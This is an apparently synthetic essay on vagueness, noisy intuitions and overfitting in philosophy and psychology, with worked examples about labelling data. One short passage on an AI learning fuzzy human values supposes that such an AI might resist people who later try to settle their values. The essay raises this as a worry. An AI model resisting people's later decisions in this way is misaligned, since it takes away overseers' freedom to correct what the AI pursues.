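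A more basic worry is what makes a degree 0.6 rather than 0.61. The objection to epistemicism was that usage does not seem to fix a single boundary, and now usage has to fix a number for every height. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury comments that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Nicholas Smith responds by allowing a vague word to have many acceptable interpretations, none of them uniquely correct. That seems a more accurate view of the numbers, but it means that averaging people's ratings to two decimal places would give a precision that the concept does not have.

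### Disagreement without error

Wright thinks that supervaluationists, and others who put borderline cases in a gap between true and false, misunderstand those cases. If neither "tall" nor "not tall" is true of a man, anyone who gives either answer is mistaken. But competent speakers regularly give different answers about borderline cases, and we don't normally think they have misused the word. On Wright's account, this permissible disagreement is "of the very essence of vagueness", and usage has not ruled out either answer.

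This also gives Wright a reply to an argument of Williamson's. "He is tall" is true exactly when he is tall, so if the sentence is not true, he is not tall. If "he is not tall" is not true either, then he is not not tall, which contradicts the first conclusion. The argument applies to anyone who says that neither sentence is true, but not to someone who says only that the matter has been left open.

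Diana Raffman has developed a detailed theory of this kind. Suppose we go through a series of ages from 60 down to 20 and ask when "old" stops applying to a ballerina. One competent speaker may stop at 33 and another at 32, and the same speaker may stop at a different age next time. Each stopping place is arbitrary, and nobody else is obliged to stop there. "She is old", said of a 32-year-old dancer, is true relative to some of these ways of using the word and false relative to others. Step 2 of the paradox is false relative to all of them, because every speaker has to stop somewhere.

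If this is right, neither the 60 nor the 40 made an error about the man of 181 cm, and the majority answer is only the more popular usage. Someone is still wrong if they say that a man of 195 cm is not tall, or if, in the same sitting and with the same comparison in mind, they call a man of 181 cm tall and a man of 183 cm not tall. A developer can remove these errors without deciding where "tall" begins.

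The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness objects that borderline cases differ from other matters of permissible choice. A person who writes "judgment" and learns that "judgement" is also correct has no reason to change anything. But if you believe your ferry is seaworthy and then learn that it is a borderline case, you should become less confident. It would be odd to reply that "seaworthy" is one of the permitted descriptions. The objection seems right about the ferry, where people use the word to decide whether to board. It has less force for "tall", where often little depends on the answer. Developers may therefore have reason to treat borderline labels differently when the labels guide decisions about safety.

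A single theory need not explain all of a split in judgements. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science favours a combination, in which someone who judges that Safia is tall may be unsure of both Safia's height and the threshold for "tall". Misjudging a height is an error on any theory, so philosophers dispute only the part of the split that comes from uncertainty about the threshold.

### Whether vague words are defective

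If usage leaves so many questions open, people might do better with precise words. Lipman's argument appears to support this, since it shows that a speaker and listener who want the same outcome gain nothing when the speaker chooses between words at random. Lipman argued that this holds even when speakers are unsure of the facts, because an unsure speaker has a set of probabilities in mind and can follow a fixed rule that matches each such set to a word.

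Égré and Spector accept that, but argue that the best word under such a rule may be a vague one. In their example, someone wants to tell a friend how many people attended an event, and attendance comes in multiples of ten. The speaker thinks 40 is by far the most likely number, but can rule out only 0 and 80.

| Number attending | Speaker's belief | Friend, after "between 10 and 70" | Friend, after "around 40" |
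|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 80 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 or 70 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 20 or 60 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 30 or 50 (each) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The friend who hears "between 10 and 70" has no reason to prefer any number in that range. But "around 40" means "within some distance of 40", and the friend does not know which distance. If distances of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 are equally likely, 40 is within all five distances, 30 is within four, and 0 is within only one. So the friend who hears "around 40" considers 40 the most likely number, as the speaker does.

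To compare the two messages, Égré and Spector measure how far the friend's probabilities are from the speaker's:

D = Σ P_speaker(k) × log [P_speaker(k) / P_friend(k)]

The sum runs over every possible number k, and a smaller D is better. D is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40". A narrower range such as "between 30 and 50" would make D infinite, because the friend would rule out numbers that the speaker thinks possible.

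The comparison leaves out messages that state the probabilities. Reciting the speaker's column of the table would do better than saying "around 40", but few people talk like that, and Égré and Spector note that a full account would have to include the effort. Even so, the example undermines the idea that a vague word is a failed attempt at a precise one. A developer who cleaned the data by replacing "around 40" with "40" would remove the speaker's uncertainty.

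Ignorance of the facts does not explain every borderline case, since people can hesitate to call a man tall even when they know his exact height. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes a creature that has only two calls, a hoot and a yelp, and must use one of them to tell its partner about a fruit tree. For some trees the choice is hard because either call has about the same risk of misleading the partner. Knowing more about the tree would not help the creature choose, but knowing more about how its partner will react would. A labeller who has to answer "sport" or "not a sport" about chess may be in a similar position, even if they know everything relevant about chess.

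### Probability, fuzziness and better definitions

People who work on AI have a similar dispute about whether probability can represent fuzziness. Bayesians describe beliefs by giving each statement a probability of being true. This fits the noise view, because the statement is then either true or false and only the believer is uncertain.

Critics reply that many statements are not simply true or false. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. Does the prediction come true if people have by then changed their genes so much that they are a different species, or have all uploaded their minds to computers? If the friend never thought of these possibilities, there may be no fact about whether the prediction included them. Critics also want a notion of truth that has room for approximate descriptions. "The Earth is a sphere", for example, is wrong in detail but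 much closer to the truth than "the Earth is flat".

Bayesians have two main answers. One is that an intermediate degree of truth leaves out important information. A person who says that a shop is 500 metres away may be out by 20 metres, and this error should be measured as a distance rather than as a reduced degree of truth. Likewise, "large" means different things in different contexts, and a single number does not show which meaning the speaker intended. This is a good objection to using a score such as 0.6 as a complete description of a judgement.

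The other answer is that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of the friend's prediction as an unknown quantity and remain uncertain about it even after learning every physical fact, including those about the friend's brain. Similarly, in a simple statistical model of a gas, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. So probability can represent fuzziness, but this creates a problem for the noise view, because if no further fact would remove the uncertainty, the probability no longer measures how likely people are to be wrong about something they could find out.

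A related debate is whether "cooperation" can be defined mathematically. Some researchers want such a definition so that they can train AI systems to cooperate and test whether they do. Sceptics argue that the word spread from one situation to another over centuries, partly by accident, so any short definition will probably fail somewhere. For example, defining cooperation as whatever maximises a group's total welfare would count people who never interact as cooperating. The sceptics concede that they can't prove that no good definition exists, and such definitions are sometimes found.

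A question can seem to have no answer when it does have one, so it can be a mistake to give up on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of where a snake's tail begins, which is where its ribs end.

Others reply that researchers should stop trying to define the fuzzy concept and look for a similar but crisp one that serves the same purpose better. Mathematicians did this with "function" and "polyhedron". They found more exact concepts that were better for proving things, rather than discovering what people had meant all along. The sceptics largely agree, provided researchers remember that the new concept may leave out part of the old one. Researchers who adopt a crisp definition of cooperation can relabel their data to fit it. But they chose that definition, just as the town chose where to draw the line between sports and other activities, so the earlier labels do not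 become mistakes.

The stakes are higher when the fuzzy concept is "what people value" and an AI acts on it. One proposal is to have the AI learn its own boundaries from human examples, as image classifiers learn to separate cats from dogs. The proposal accepts that some fuzziness would remain even if the AI knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. An objector asks whether such an AI would waste enormous resources on values that people might have but do not. It might even resist people who later tried to make up their minds. The reply is that some waste is better than the AI pursuing a precise but wrong version of human values with all its power.

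The objection about waste assumes that people have real values that the AI could learn, and would miss if it treated the fuzziness as permanent. If people have not settled what they value, studying them more closely will not give the AI an answer. The worry about resistance is then the more serious of the two, because people need to remain free to decide.

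## Deciding when a simple rule may overrule intuitions

Almost every simple moral principle conflicts with somebody's intuition about a particular case, and we then have to give up one or the other. Hanson's essay on medical ethics, *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), compares this choice to fitting a curve, where the intuitions are the data points and the principle is the curve. The larger the errors we expect in the intuitions, the simpler the curve should be.

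Suppose someone rates how wrong five lies are. The lies do increasing amounts of harm, numbered from 1 to 5, and the ratings are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The simple principle that a lie is exactly as wrong as it is harmful fits every rating except the third, which is one point too high. But the third lie deceived a close friend, so a more complicated principle that adds a point for betraying a friend fits all five.

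Hanson's method multiplies two numbers for each principle. The prior is how plausible the principle seemed before we saw the ratings, and the likelihood is how probable these ratings would be if the principle were true. Suppose the simple principle seemed ten times as plausible beforehand, and the errors in the ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

odds in favour of the simple principle = 10 × e^(−1/(2σ²))

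If σ is a quarter of a point, an error of a whole point is very unlikely, and the odds are about 300 to 1 in favour of the complicated principle. If σ is a whole point, such errors are common, and the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the simple principle.

The simple principle wins here only because it started with a higher prior probability. With equal priors, the complicated principle would be slightly more probable, because it fits the judgements better. Large errors in the judgements weaken the evidence for the exception without reversing it, so the prior determines the result.

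Another reason to prefer the simple principle is that it can give better predictions even when the truth is more complicated. Suppose betraying a friend really adds half a point and σ is one point. If we estimate the effect from that single rating, we will typically be off by one point, whereas if we ignore betrayal, we will be off by only half a point.

### Minimal morality

Hanson later took the argument to its limit and asked what we should believe if our moral intuitions contain very large errors. Besides framing effects and the differences between people and cultures, Hanson points out that moral philosophers don't much trust the intuitions of people outside their profession, and takes this as agreement that error rates are high. (It may only mean that they think other people's error rates are high.)

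Hanson then looks for the simplest pattern in our intuitions. If you drop a pencil and want it back, you should pick it up, and if a magazine article bores you, you should skip to the next one. In millions of such cases, it is fine for people to do what they want when nobody else cares. Hanson infers that an outcome is better the more each person wants it. It follows that a change is an improvement if it gives somebody more of what they want without leaving anyone else with less of what they want. From there, the usual arguments in economics lead to efficiency as the measure of a good outcome.

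This principle also explains much of what more specific rules require. Lying is usually wrong because liars tend to gain less than the people who believe them lose. When people disapprove of something that does them no other harm, Hanson counts their disapproval as one more thing they want.

A reader objected that picking up a pencil is not a moral matter, so our intuitions about it are not evidence for a moral principle. Even if they were, a rule that fits easy cases may not extend to hard ones. Nobody else cares about the pencil, but moral disputes usually arise when people want incompatible things. If two patients need the same kidney, we can't tell from the pencil cases whether to give it to the one who wants it more or the one who has waited longer.

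### Whether there is enough evidence for complicated values

Some people who work on making AI serve human values reject Hanson's conclusion and think those values really are complicated. They accept that noisy data can justify a simple curve even when the truth is complicated, but think we have enough data for something more detailed. In the example of the lies, averaging sixteen independent ratings of each lie would reduce the error from one point to a quarter of a point. If the averages were still 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, the odds would change from 6 to 1 in favour of the simple principle to about 300 to 1 in favour of the exception.

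Some statisticians share this attitude. *Against parsimony* (2004), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, endorses the view that deliberately limiting a model's complexity is not fruitful when the problem is clearly complex. On this view, if a simple model does better than a particular complex one, one should build a different complex model that includes whatever made the simple one work.

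The critics also worry about how people would apply a simple principle. Someone who has to justify every decision by the same four commandments will need elaborate reasoning to fit their real values into them, and can easily make mistakes or cheat. Even "want" is hard to apply, since a smoker may want a cigarette and also want the craving to stop.

The critics' alternative is smoothing. To judge a new lie, we would average the verdicts on the ten most similar lies that people have already judged, without any general formula. They see equality before the law as a familiar example. A perfect judge might treat each defendant a little differently, but real judges with that much freedom would favour their friends and relatives. So the law can be long and detailed, but it has to treat similar cases alike.

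Defenders of simple principles reply that noise limits both formulas and averaging. Suppose we have a billion judgements, so noisy that together they are only as informative as a thousand clear ones. A formula should then have about a thousand adjustable numbers, and each average should cover about a million neighbours. If the billion judgements are only as informative as ten clear ones, the formula should have ten adjustable numbers and each average should cover a hundred million neighbours. A formula is also easier to remember and explain. This matters because much of morality consists of norms that people enforce on one another, and they need to check whether someone is following them.

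This is a good answer to the claim that averaging avoids the problem of noise, but it does not show that morality is simple. A formula with a thousand adjustable numbers would be nothing like minimal morality. The dispute therefore depends on how many clear judgements would give as much information as our noisy ones, which neither side has estimated. Averaging also gives little guidance about situations unlike any that people have judged before.

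The dispute affects one way of building an AI, which would start from a detailed picture of human psychology and work out what people would value if they knew more. If Hanson is right, such an AI should apparently discard most of the detail as error and end up with a few simple principles, which people could perhaps work out themselves and program in. The critics reject this shortcut because nobody knows in advance whether the result would be simple. They also think the AI should keep the detail and reject a particular conclusion only after judging it to be mistaken.

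Smoothing is a very different procedure from this, because it discounts any judgement that stands out from its neighbours, even if nobody can find a fault in it.

### Counterexamples to a definition of knowledge

Philosophers have a similar dispute about concepts. On a traditional definition, knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, and philosophers have invented many more. In one well-known case, someone sees that a clock that has always been reliable shows three o'clock, and believes that it is three. It is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true and justified, but most people would deny that it is knowledge.

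Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that philosophers may have been wrong to give up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Intuitions are unreliable in many areas, and Weatherson thinks a common feature of the faulty ones is that respecting them would mean abandoning a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and idiosyncratic one. Intuitions about cases like the stopped clock look faulty by this test.

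Weinberg explains in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* how, on Weatherson's view, nearly everyone could be wrong about whether "knowledge" applies to a case, even though the word's meaning depends partly on how people use it. Weatherson holds that a word refers to whatever property best combines closeness to people's usage with naturalness. A property is natural, roughly, if it marks a real rather than arbitrary division in the world. If justified true belief is natural enough, "knowledge" may refer to it even though people's usage departs from it in a few cases.

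Weinberg objects that we can't tell which properties are more natural. For example, nobody knows how to find out whether justified true belief is more natural than true belief produced by a reliable process. Weinberg prefers to argue from noise, and sums up Hanson's argument as "more noise means simpler curves".

Experiments suggest that verdicts on philosophical cases can change with the order of the cases, the framing and even the font. Weinberg thinks Gettier cases are noisier than most. In an experiment by Powell and colleagues, people read about a detective who "thought" a suspect was guilty, and after a short delay had to fill in the missing verb from memory. In one Gettier story, nearly half of them misremembered the verb as "knew". Turri and colleagues found that irrelevant similarities matter too. If someone believes they have a pen, and a thief has swapped it for a nearly identical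 one, people are fairly willing to say that the owner knows they have a pen. People are much less willing to attribute knowledge when what makes the belief true is quite unlike what the believer had in mind.

Other evidence favours the counterexamples. Weinberg and two colleagues reported signs that cultures differ in their verdicts on Gettier cases, but later experiments failed to replicate this. It is also extremely rare for even a small majority to say that the person in a standard Gettier case has knowledge. Weinberg therefore does not endorse the old definition, but thinks philosophers should take seriously the possibility that it is correct.

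Even this may overstate the case for the old definition, because several of these effects are not noise in the sense that matters here. A nearly identical pen influences most readers in the same direction, so its effect will shrink only if we average over many stories with different irrelevant details. The general verdict on Gettier cases has already survived many changes of story, so there is little reason to think it would disappear too.

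In *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, Weinberg (2016) shows why we need to know more about intuitions than how reliable they are. Imagine two devices that test whether a liquid is an acid or a base. The first is right only 51 per cent of the time, but its errors are independent, so the majority of about 6,800 readings of the same sample will be right 95 per cent of the time. The second is right 95 per cent of the time but always gives the same reading for the same sample, so repeating a test is useless. If we test fifteen samples with it, the chance that all fifteen readings are right is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent.

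Weinberg thinks philosophers are in much the same situation as someone with the second device. If each of their verdicts is 95 per cent reliable, a theory that fits fifteen famous cases perfectly has more likely than not fitted at least one mistaken verdict. This is a good reason not to insist on a perfect fit, but it doesn't show which verdict to reject.

### A curve through every point

Williamson thinks that philosophers have learned too little from scientists about this danger. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of the book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), points out that a polynomial can pass exactly through any finite set of measurements if it has as many adjustable coefficients as there are measurements. For the five ratings of lies, with x as the harm and y as the rating, the polynomial is

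y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4

This matches the ratings of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 exactly. But it predicts a rating of 16 for a lie that does 6 units of harm, and 52 for one that does 7. The best straight line, y = x + 0.2, misses every rating slightly but predicts 6.2 and 7.2 for those two lies.

Now suppose we obtain a sixth rating, of 6 for a lie that does 6 units of harm. We can find a new polynomial that passes through all six ratings, but its prediction for 7 units is completely different:

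| Ratings used | Polynomial's prediction at 7 | Straight line's prediction at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 52 | 7.2 |
| First six | −8 | 7.1 |

The odd rating, for the lie to a friend, causes all these problems. The polynomial also hides it, because a curve that passes through every point has no outliers. The straight line misses the third rating by 0.8 and the other four by only 0.2, so we can see which rating to check.

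Williamson believes that something similar happened to the definition of knowledge. Whenever someone found a counterexample, philosophers added another condition, but soon there were counterexamples to the new definition too. He compares this to ancient astronomers adding another small circle to a planet's orbit whenever the planet didn't appear where they expected.

The comparison is suggestive, but adding one condition for betrayal or stopped clocks is much less extreme than giving every case its own coefficient. Complexity is also hard to measure. Counting the conditions in a definition is unreliable, as is counting the adjustable numbers in an equation. As Williamson notes, a wave has only three such numbers (its height, frequency and starting point) and can fit all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough. A cubic curve has four, yet scientists would find it bizarre to choose the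 wave for data that a cubic fits equally well, unless they had some reason to expect waves.

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, extends the warning to ethics. A moral model here takes the facts of a situation and predicts what is right or wrong. Kant held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, which seems to rule out inequality between husband and wife, but he also accepted the husband's superiority. Powers interprets this as an extra clause that makes the model agree with what people around Kant took for granted, but doesn't claim that Kant actually reasoned this way. The clause then leads to further mistakes, such as approval of unequal incomes and unequal roles in public life.

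Modern ethicists may run the same risk. Many study variations on a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person, and they revise their principles to fit their intuition about each variation. Powers counts 25 such cases in the index of one book by the philosopher Frances Kamm.

Even so, Powers would use simplicity only to choose between models that are otherwise equally good, since a more complex model may explain more. Scientists can hold back some data and see how well a model predicts them. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, where it is unclear which data to hold back and whether there are enough good data to spare. Nobody can check whether it was right to divert the trolley the way a forecaster can check for clouds by looking at the sky. Powers therefore suggests setting requirements for the cases that shape a model.

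### Errors that everybody shares

Kant's mistake about marriage was systematic error, not noise, since most of Kant's contemporaries would have made it too.

McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, uses this point to object to the whole comparison with science. Parsimony is a preference for simpler theories, and McIntyre distinguishes two uses of it. The "non-ideal" use has strong support in science, because complex models tend to fit noise irrelevant to prediction. But McIntyre argues that when philosophical intuitions are unreliable, the cause is typically systematic bias, which parsimony does not reduce. Philosophers therefore need "ideal" parsimony, a preference for simplicity that doesn't depend on noisy data, and science gives this only weak support.

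In the lying example, non-ideal parsimony means leaving out an exception that we cannot estimate accurately. Ideal parsimony is more like the ten-to-one head start we gave the simple principle.

Suppose that betraying a friend makes no real difference to how wrong a lie is, but that a shared bias leads everyone to add a point for it. If we ask a thousand new people, they will again give the third lie a 4. The complicated principle will predict their ratings correctly, and the simple principle will mispredict the third lie's rating every time. Scientists came to trust simple curves because they predicted new data better, but here the simple principle predicts worse even though it is true.

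A developer who tests the two principles on ratings held back from training will therefore choose the complicated one. The test would give the same result if betrayal really did matter, so the developer can't use it to determine whether the extra point is a mistake.

Williamson's account of where intuitions go wrong makes the problem worse. In a summary of the book for *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson blames heuristics, quick and mostly reliable ways of answering a question. One heuristic is to ignore small differences, as when we assume that a shop that was open last week is still in business. The same heuristic makes each step of the sorites paradox seem right. Williamson holds that theories that give up standard logic to accommodate this impression are fitting an error.

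This would help epistemicism, but if everyone uses the heuristic, the error is systematic. Williamson accepts this and compares the situation to a repeatable experiment with a hidden design flaw. The usual scientific warning about noise is then not enough to justify rejecting the intuition. To do that, Williamson needs both the claim about the heuristic and the case for standard logic.

Most of the warning signs in Hanson's essay on medical ethics also point to bias. Hanson distrusts intuitions that arose from historical accidents and those that secretly benefit the people who hold them, such as the common belief among slaveholders that slaves could not manage freedom. Hanson's method allows for correlated errors, but people who expect large and highly correlated errors will end up with whatever principles they favoured beforehand, which is close to McIntyre's conclusion.

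McIntyre's objection is strong, but it depends on how much of the unreliability is bias, which may vary between subjects. If people change their verdicts from week to week for no apparent reason, the usual argument for simpler curves still applies to that part of the variation.

### What simplicity can still do

A simple principle can sometimes expose a bias. Kant's clause about husbands looks suspicious because it conflicts with a general principle that many other judgements support. But this works only if the bias affects only a few cases. If people rated every lie one point too high, a straight line could fit the ratings perfectly and still be one point too high. The simple principle may also be the biased one. "Only our own people matter", for example, is simpler than most accounts of what we owe to strangers.

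Equality before the law reduces bias in another way. A judge who must follow a rule has less freedom to favour a friend, and the people who wrote the rule usually did not know whose case it would decide. A complicated rule can limit bias this way just as well as a simple one, provided its writers fix it in advance.

Otherwise, the best reason to overrule a shared intuition is an explanation of how it goes wrong. Williamson sets a demanding standard for defending the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief by blaming a heuristic. Defenders must identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces the usual verdict on Gettier cases. They must also explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief and not to something closer to how people use the word. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

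Williamson also denies that the definition is simple, because its conditions have little to do with one another. For example, we say that animals and young children know where things are, although it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. Williamson and Weatherson both value simplicity but disagree about whether the definition has it. If they can't agree about a definition with three conditions, simplicity is unlikely to settle harder cases.

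Simple theories may be valuable for what they explain, even if they are not more likely to be true. Greco (2025), in a review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who accepts strange consequences for the sake of a general theory, such as that a single hair separates the bald from the rest. Greco's companion essay, *Biting Bullets*, defends this attitude with an example about dice. Someone learns that a die has landed on a prime number. In the standard model of belief, they now give 2, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each, and we can predict which bets they will take. The model can't represent a person who isn't sure whether 4 is prime. A more flexible model can, but we would have to put in each of the person's mistakes by hand, and it would then predict almost nothing.

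Greco prefers the rigid model, which seems sensible for many purposes. But people do make logical mistakes, and the model's usefulness is no reason to deny that. Similarly, a simple principle about harm might explain most of our judgements about lies without showing that betrayal is irrelevant.

Greco also considers the objection that modern AI models have enormous numbers of parameters and yet don't seem to overfit. According to Greco, Williamson replies that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction, and that such models don't provide understanding. This is a reasonable answer for philosophers, but it doesn't give a developer who only wants accurate predictions of what people will say any reason to prefer a simple theory.

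In a philosophy blog's discussion of the review, Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), one commenter objected that linguists can treat a local departure from competent use as a mistake, but should treat a robust pattern of use as something for their theory to explain. This seems right about the meanings of words. If competent speakers consistently refuse to say that the person with the stopped clock knows the time, it is hard to see what would make them all wrong. The objection is less convincing about morality, because if there are moral truths at all, whole societies have been wrong about slavery.

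Another commenter thought that Greco should have considered agnosticism. A geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms, but knows of no other geometry, can suspend judgement until somebody works one out. We can do the same if we can neither explain away the extra point for betraying a friend nor fit it into a good theory. A developer in this position should leave the ratings as they are and record that they conflict with the simple principle, because changing the ratings would destroy evidence that could later show whether they or the principle was wrong.

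## Measuring how much of the disagreement is random

The argument from noise to simpler rules is strongest where people change their verdicts for no apparent reason, and researchers can measure how often this happens. They ask the same people the same questions twice, far enough apart that people remember little of their first answers. They then compare how often people contradict their own earlier answers with how often they disagree with one another. Finally, they check whether the changes follow a pattern, because those that do may not be random.

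Asking each person only once can make a stable disagreement look random. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of a light that most people call one colour and a person with a form of colour blindness calls another. Each of them will give the same answer every time, so the split is not random.

### How often people contradict themselves

In the classic experiment, reported in *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" and asked whether each item belonged to the category. The students answered again about a month later. A separate group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

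| Item | Agreement between students | Same student, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member, such as a chair for furniture | Agreed | Consistent |
| Intermediate item, such as bookends for furniture | Disagreed | Often changed |
| Unrelated item, such as a cucumber for furniture | Agreed | Consistent |

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries, but the noise view predicts the same table. If "furniture" had a sharp boundary and people applied it unreliably, a small disturbance would change their answer about bookends but not about a chair or a cucumber. To compare the two explanations further, we need to know how many answers changed.

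According to Verheyen and colleagues, 17 per cent of the answers in this experiment went against the majority, and 12 per cent changed between sessions. We can compare these figures with what would happen if the students were all alike. Suppose that everyone has the same chance p of saying "yes" to a given item and answers afresh each time, as if tossing the same weighted coin. A changed answer is then either a "yes" followed by a "no" or the reverse, so

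chance of a change = 2p(1 − p)

The 17 per cent is an average, so the share of answers that would change depends on how the minority answers were spread over the items. If every item had a minority of 17 per cent, 28 per cent of answers would change (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). If the students split evenly on 34 per cent of the items and all agreed on the rest, half the answers to the evenly split items would change, which is 17 per cent of all answers. Any other spread gives a figure between 17 and 28 per cent.

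The observed 12 per cent is below this whole range. The students therefore had individual leanings that lasted at least a month, rather than all choosing at random with the same odds.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is random. Two students give different answers about an item between 17 and 28 per cent of the time, while one student's two answers differ 12 per cent of the time. Variation within people therefore accounts for between 43 per cent (12 out of 28) and 71 per cent (12 out of 17) of the disagreement between students, and lasting differences account for the rest. Verheyen and colleagues also mention a 2006 replication in which 19 per cent of answers went against the majority and 10 per cent changed. By the same method, variation within people accounts for between 32 and 53 per cent of the disagreement in that replication.

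For a single item, we can give one figure instead of a range. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, asked 32 students twice, two weeks apart, whether chess is a sport. They said "no" 58 per cent of the time, and 17 per cent of them changed their answer. If every student had answered at random each time, with a 58 per cent chance of saying "no", 49 per cent would have changed. Inconsistency in individual students' answers therefore accounts for only about a third of the disagreement over chess.

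This counts against the simplest version of the noise view, in which everyone has the same rule and sometimes slips. Suppose the rule says that chess is not a sport, and each student departs from it at random 9 per cent of the time. That would produce about the right number of changed answers, 17 per cent, but only 9 per cent of all answers would be "sport", when in fact 42 per cent were. If slips were frequent enough to produce 42 per cent, nearly half the students would have changed their answers.

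Memory could make people look more consistent than they are. In another experiment by Hampton and colleagues, 13 of 32 students admitted trying to remember their earlier answers. This made no detectable difference to how consistent they were, but only a large effect would be detectable in a group that small.

### A smooth curve with systematic exceptions

If the changed answers were mostly random, we might expect the averages over many people to be orderly, and to a large extent they are. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items from 1978, in 17 categories. He used the typicality ratings from one group of students to predict how often the other group would say "yes". After a correction for differences between the categories, the prediction was

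P(yes) = Φ(0.57 × typicality − 2.91)

This is the same S-shaped curve as for "tall", with typicality on a ten-point scale in place of height. An item rated 3 has a 12 per cent chance of a "yes", an item rated 5 has 48 per cent, and an item rated 7 has 86 per cent. The curve accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation between items. Some items were easy to predict because almost everyone agreed on them, such as whether a car is an animal. Among the 324 items that were neither almost always accepted nor almost always rejected, the curve accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation (a correlation of 0.85 between prediction and result).

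Among the exceptions, students rated whales, porpoises and seals as fairly typical fish but seldom called them fish. They called tomatoes and olives fruit more often than the ratings predicted, and called refrigerators and sewing machines furniture less often. Random error would not produce deviations like these. Hampton asked 20 more students about the items and found several causes. For example, people gave low typicality ratings to things they had barely heard of, such as lampreys, but still put them in the right category. They also relied on appearance more when rating typicality than when deciding whether something was a fish.

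He then checked whether the remaining deviations were noise, in which case a new group's answers should not have helped to predict them. But when he added the new students' yes-or-no answers to the analysis, the share of variation it explained among the borderline items rose from 81 to 83 per cent. This small improvement means that the two groups of students shared some deviations from the curve that none of the proposed causes explained. A developer who smoothed the labels towards the curve would remove those shared deviations, as well as those that reflect the students' knowledge that whales are not fish.

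The curve does not show what happens within any one person. Hampton notes that the analysis combines answers across people, and so mixes differences between them with changes within them. He defends this because the items people disagreed about were also the ones on which they changed their minds. That is a reasonable defence of using group data to study the categories, but it does not mean the two kinds of variation are equal in size.

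A good fit also doesn't support the idea of a hidden boundary, because the same curve can describe partial membership. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) uses it to measure how far an item belongs to a category. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to other birds to be full members, although robins are more typical. On this account, bookends are partly furniture, and the share of people who say "yes" indicates how much.

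### Separating cut-offs from criteria

The lasting differences between people could be in where they set the cut-off or in which criterion they use. The pattern of each person's answers across several items can distinguish the two.

Suppose that everybody judges by effort, and that swimming takes more effort than hiking, which takes more than darts. People with different cut-offs will then produce lists that fit inside one another:

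| Person | Swimming | Hiking | Darts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | No | No |
| Moderate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lenient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody who judges by effort should accept darts and reject hiking, however strict or lenient they are. If many people do so, they are probably using another criterion, on which darts ranks above hiking.

A single odd answer might be a slip, so researchers need a method that allows for slips. Verheyen and Storms's mixture model assumes that people belong to a few groups, each with its own ranking of the items, and that members of a group differ only in their cut-offs. The model estimates the rankings, the cut-offs and each person's group together, by finding the combination that makes the observed answers most probable.

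Adding groups always improves the fit to the answers, which risks overfitting. Verheyen and Storms therefore chose the number of groups with the lowest score on a measure that penalises each additional group. For the sports answers, they chose two groups, which scored 3,290, compared with 3,531 for one and 3,413 for three.

Their data came from 250 students who each judged 24 items in eight categories. One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, so people seemed to differ only in how strict they were. Sports, tools, fish and insects needed two groups, and sciences needed three. The two sports groups contained 51 and 49 per cent of the students. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91, but they disagreed about chess, billiards, hiking and darts. One group ranked darts well above hiking, and the other reversed the order. People can therefore understand each other when they talk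 about sport and still use different criteria for a few cases.

### When one person changes criterion

Psychologists had usually assumed that criteria differ only between people, and that a person who changes their answer has become stricter or more lenient. Verheyen and colleagues tested this by giving 60 students the same 132 items twice, about a month apart. Three of the categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and the other three were defined by a purpose, such as things you would rescue from a burning house.

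Students changed 16 per cent of their answers in the ordinary categories and 19 per cent in the others. Only eight of the 132 items had no changed answers, and all eight were obvious members of their categories, such as tennis, goldfish, hammers and, in the burning-house category, people.

The researchers combined these answers with those from earlier studies and applied the mixture model, treating each student's two sessions as if they came from two different people. A change of group between sessions suggested a change of criterion. For sports, 14 of the 59 students who had changed at least one answer also changed group. Across all six categories, students changed group in 67 of the 344 cases where they had changed at least one answer, or about a fifth. Most students (73 per cent) changed group in at least one category.

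A student who thinks of sport as exercise one month and as competition the next will change several answers together, in a predictable direction, so these changes are not independent errors. Averaging the student's two answers about darts mixes two meanings of "sport" and may produce an answer the student would never give.

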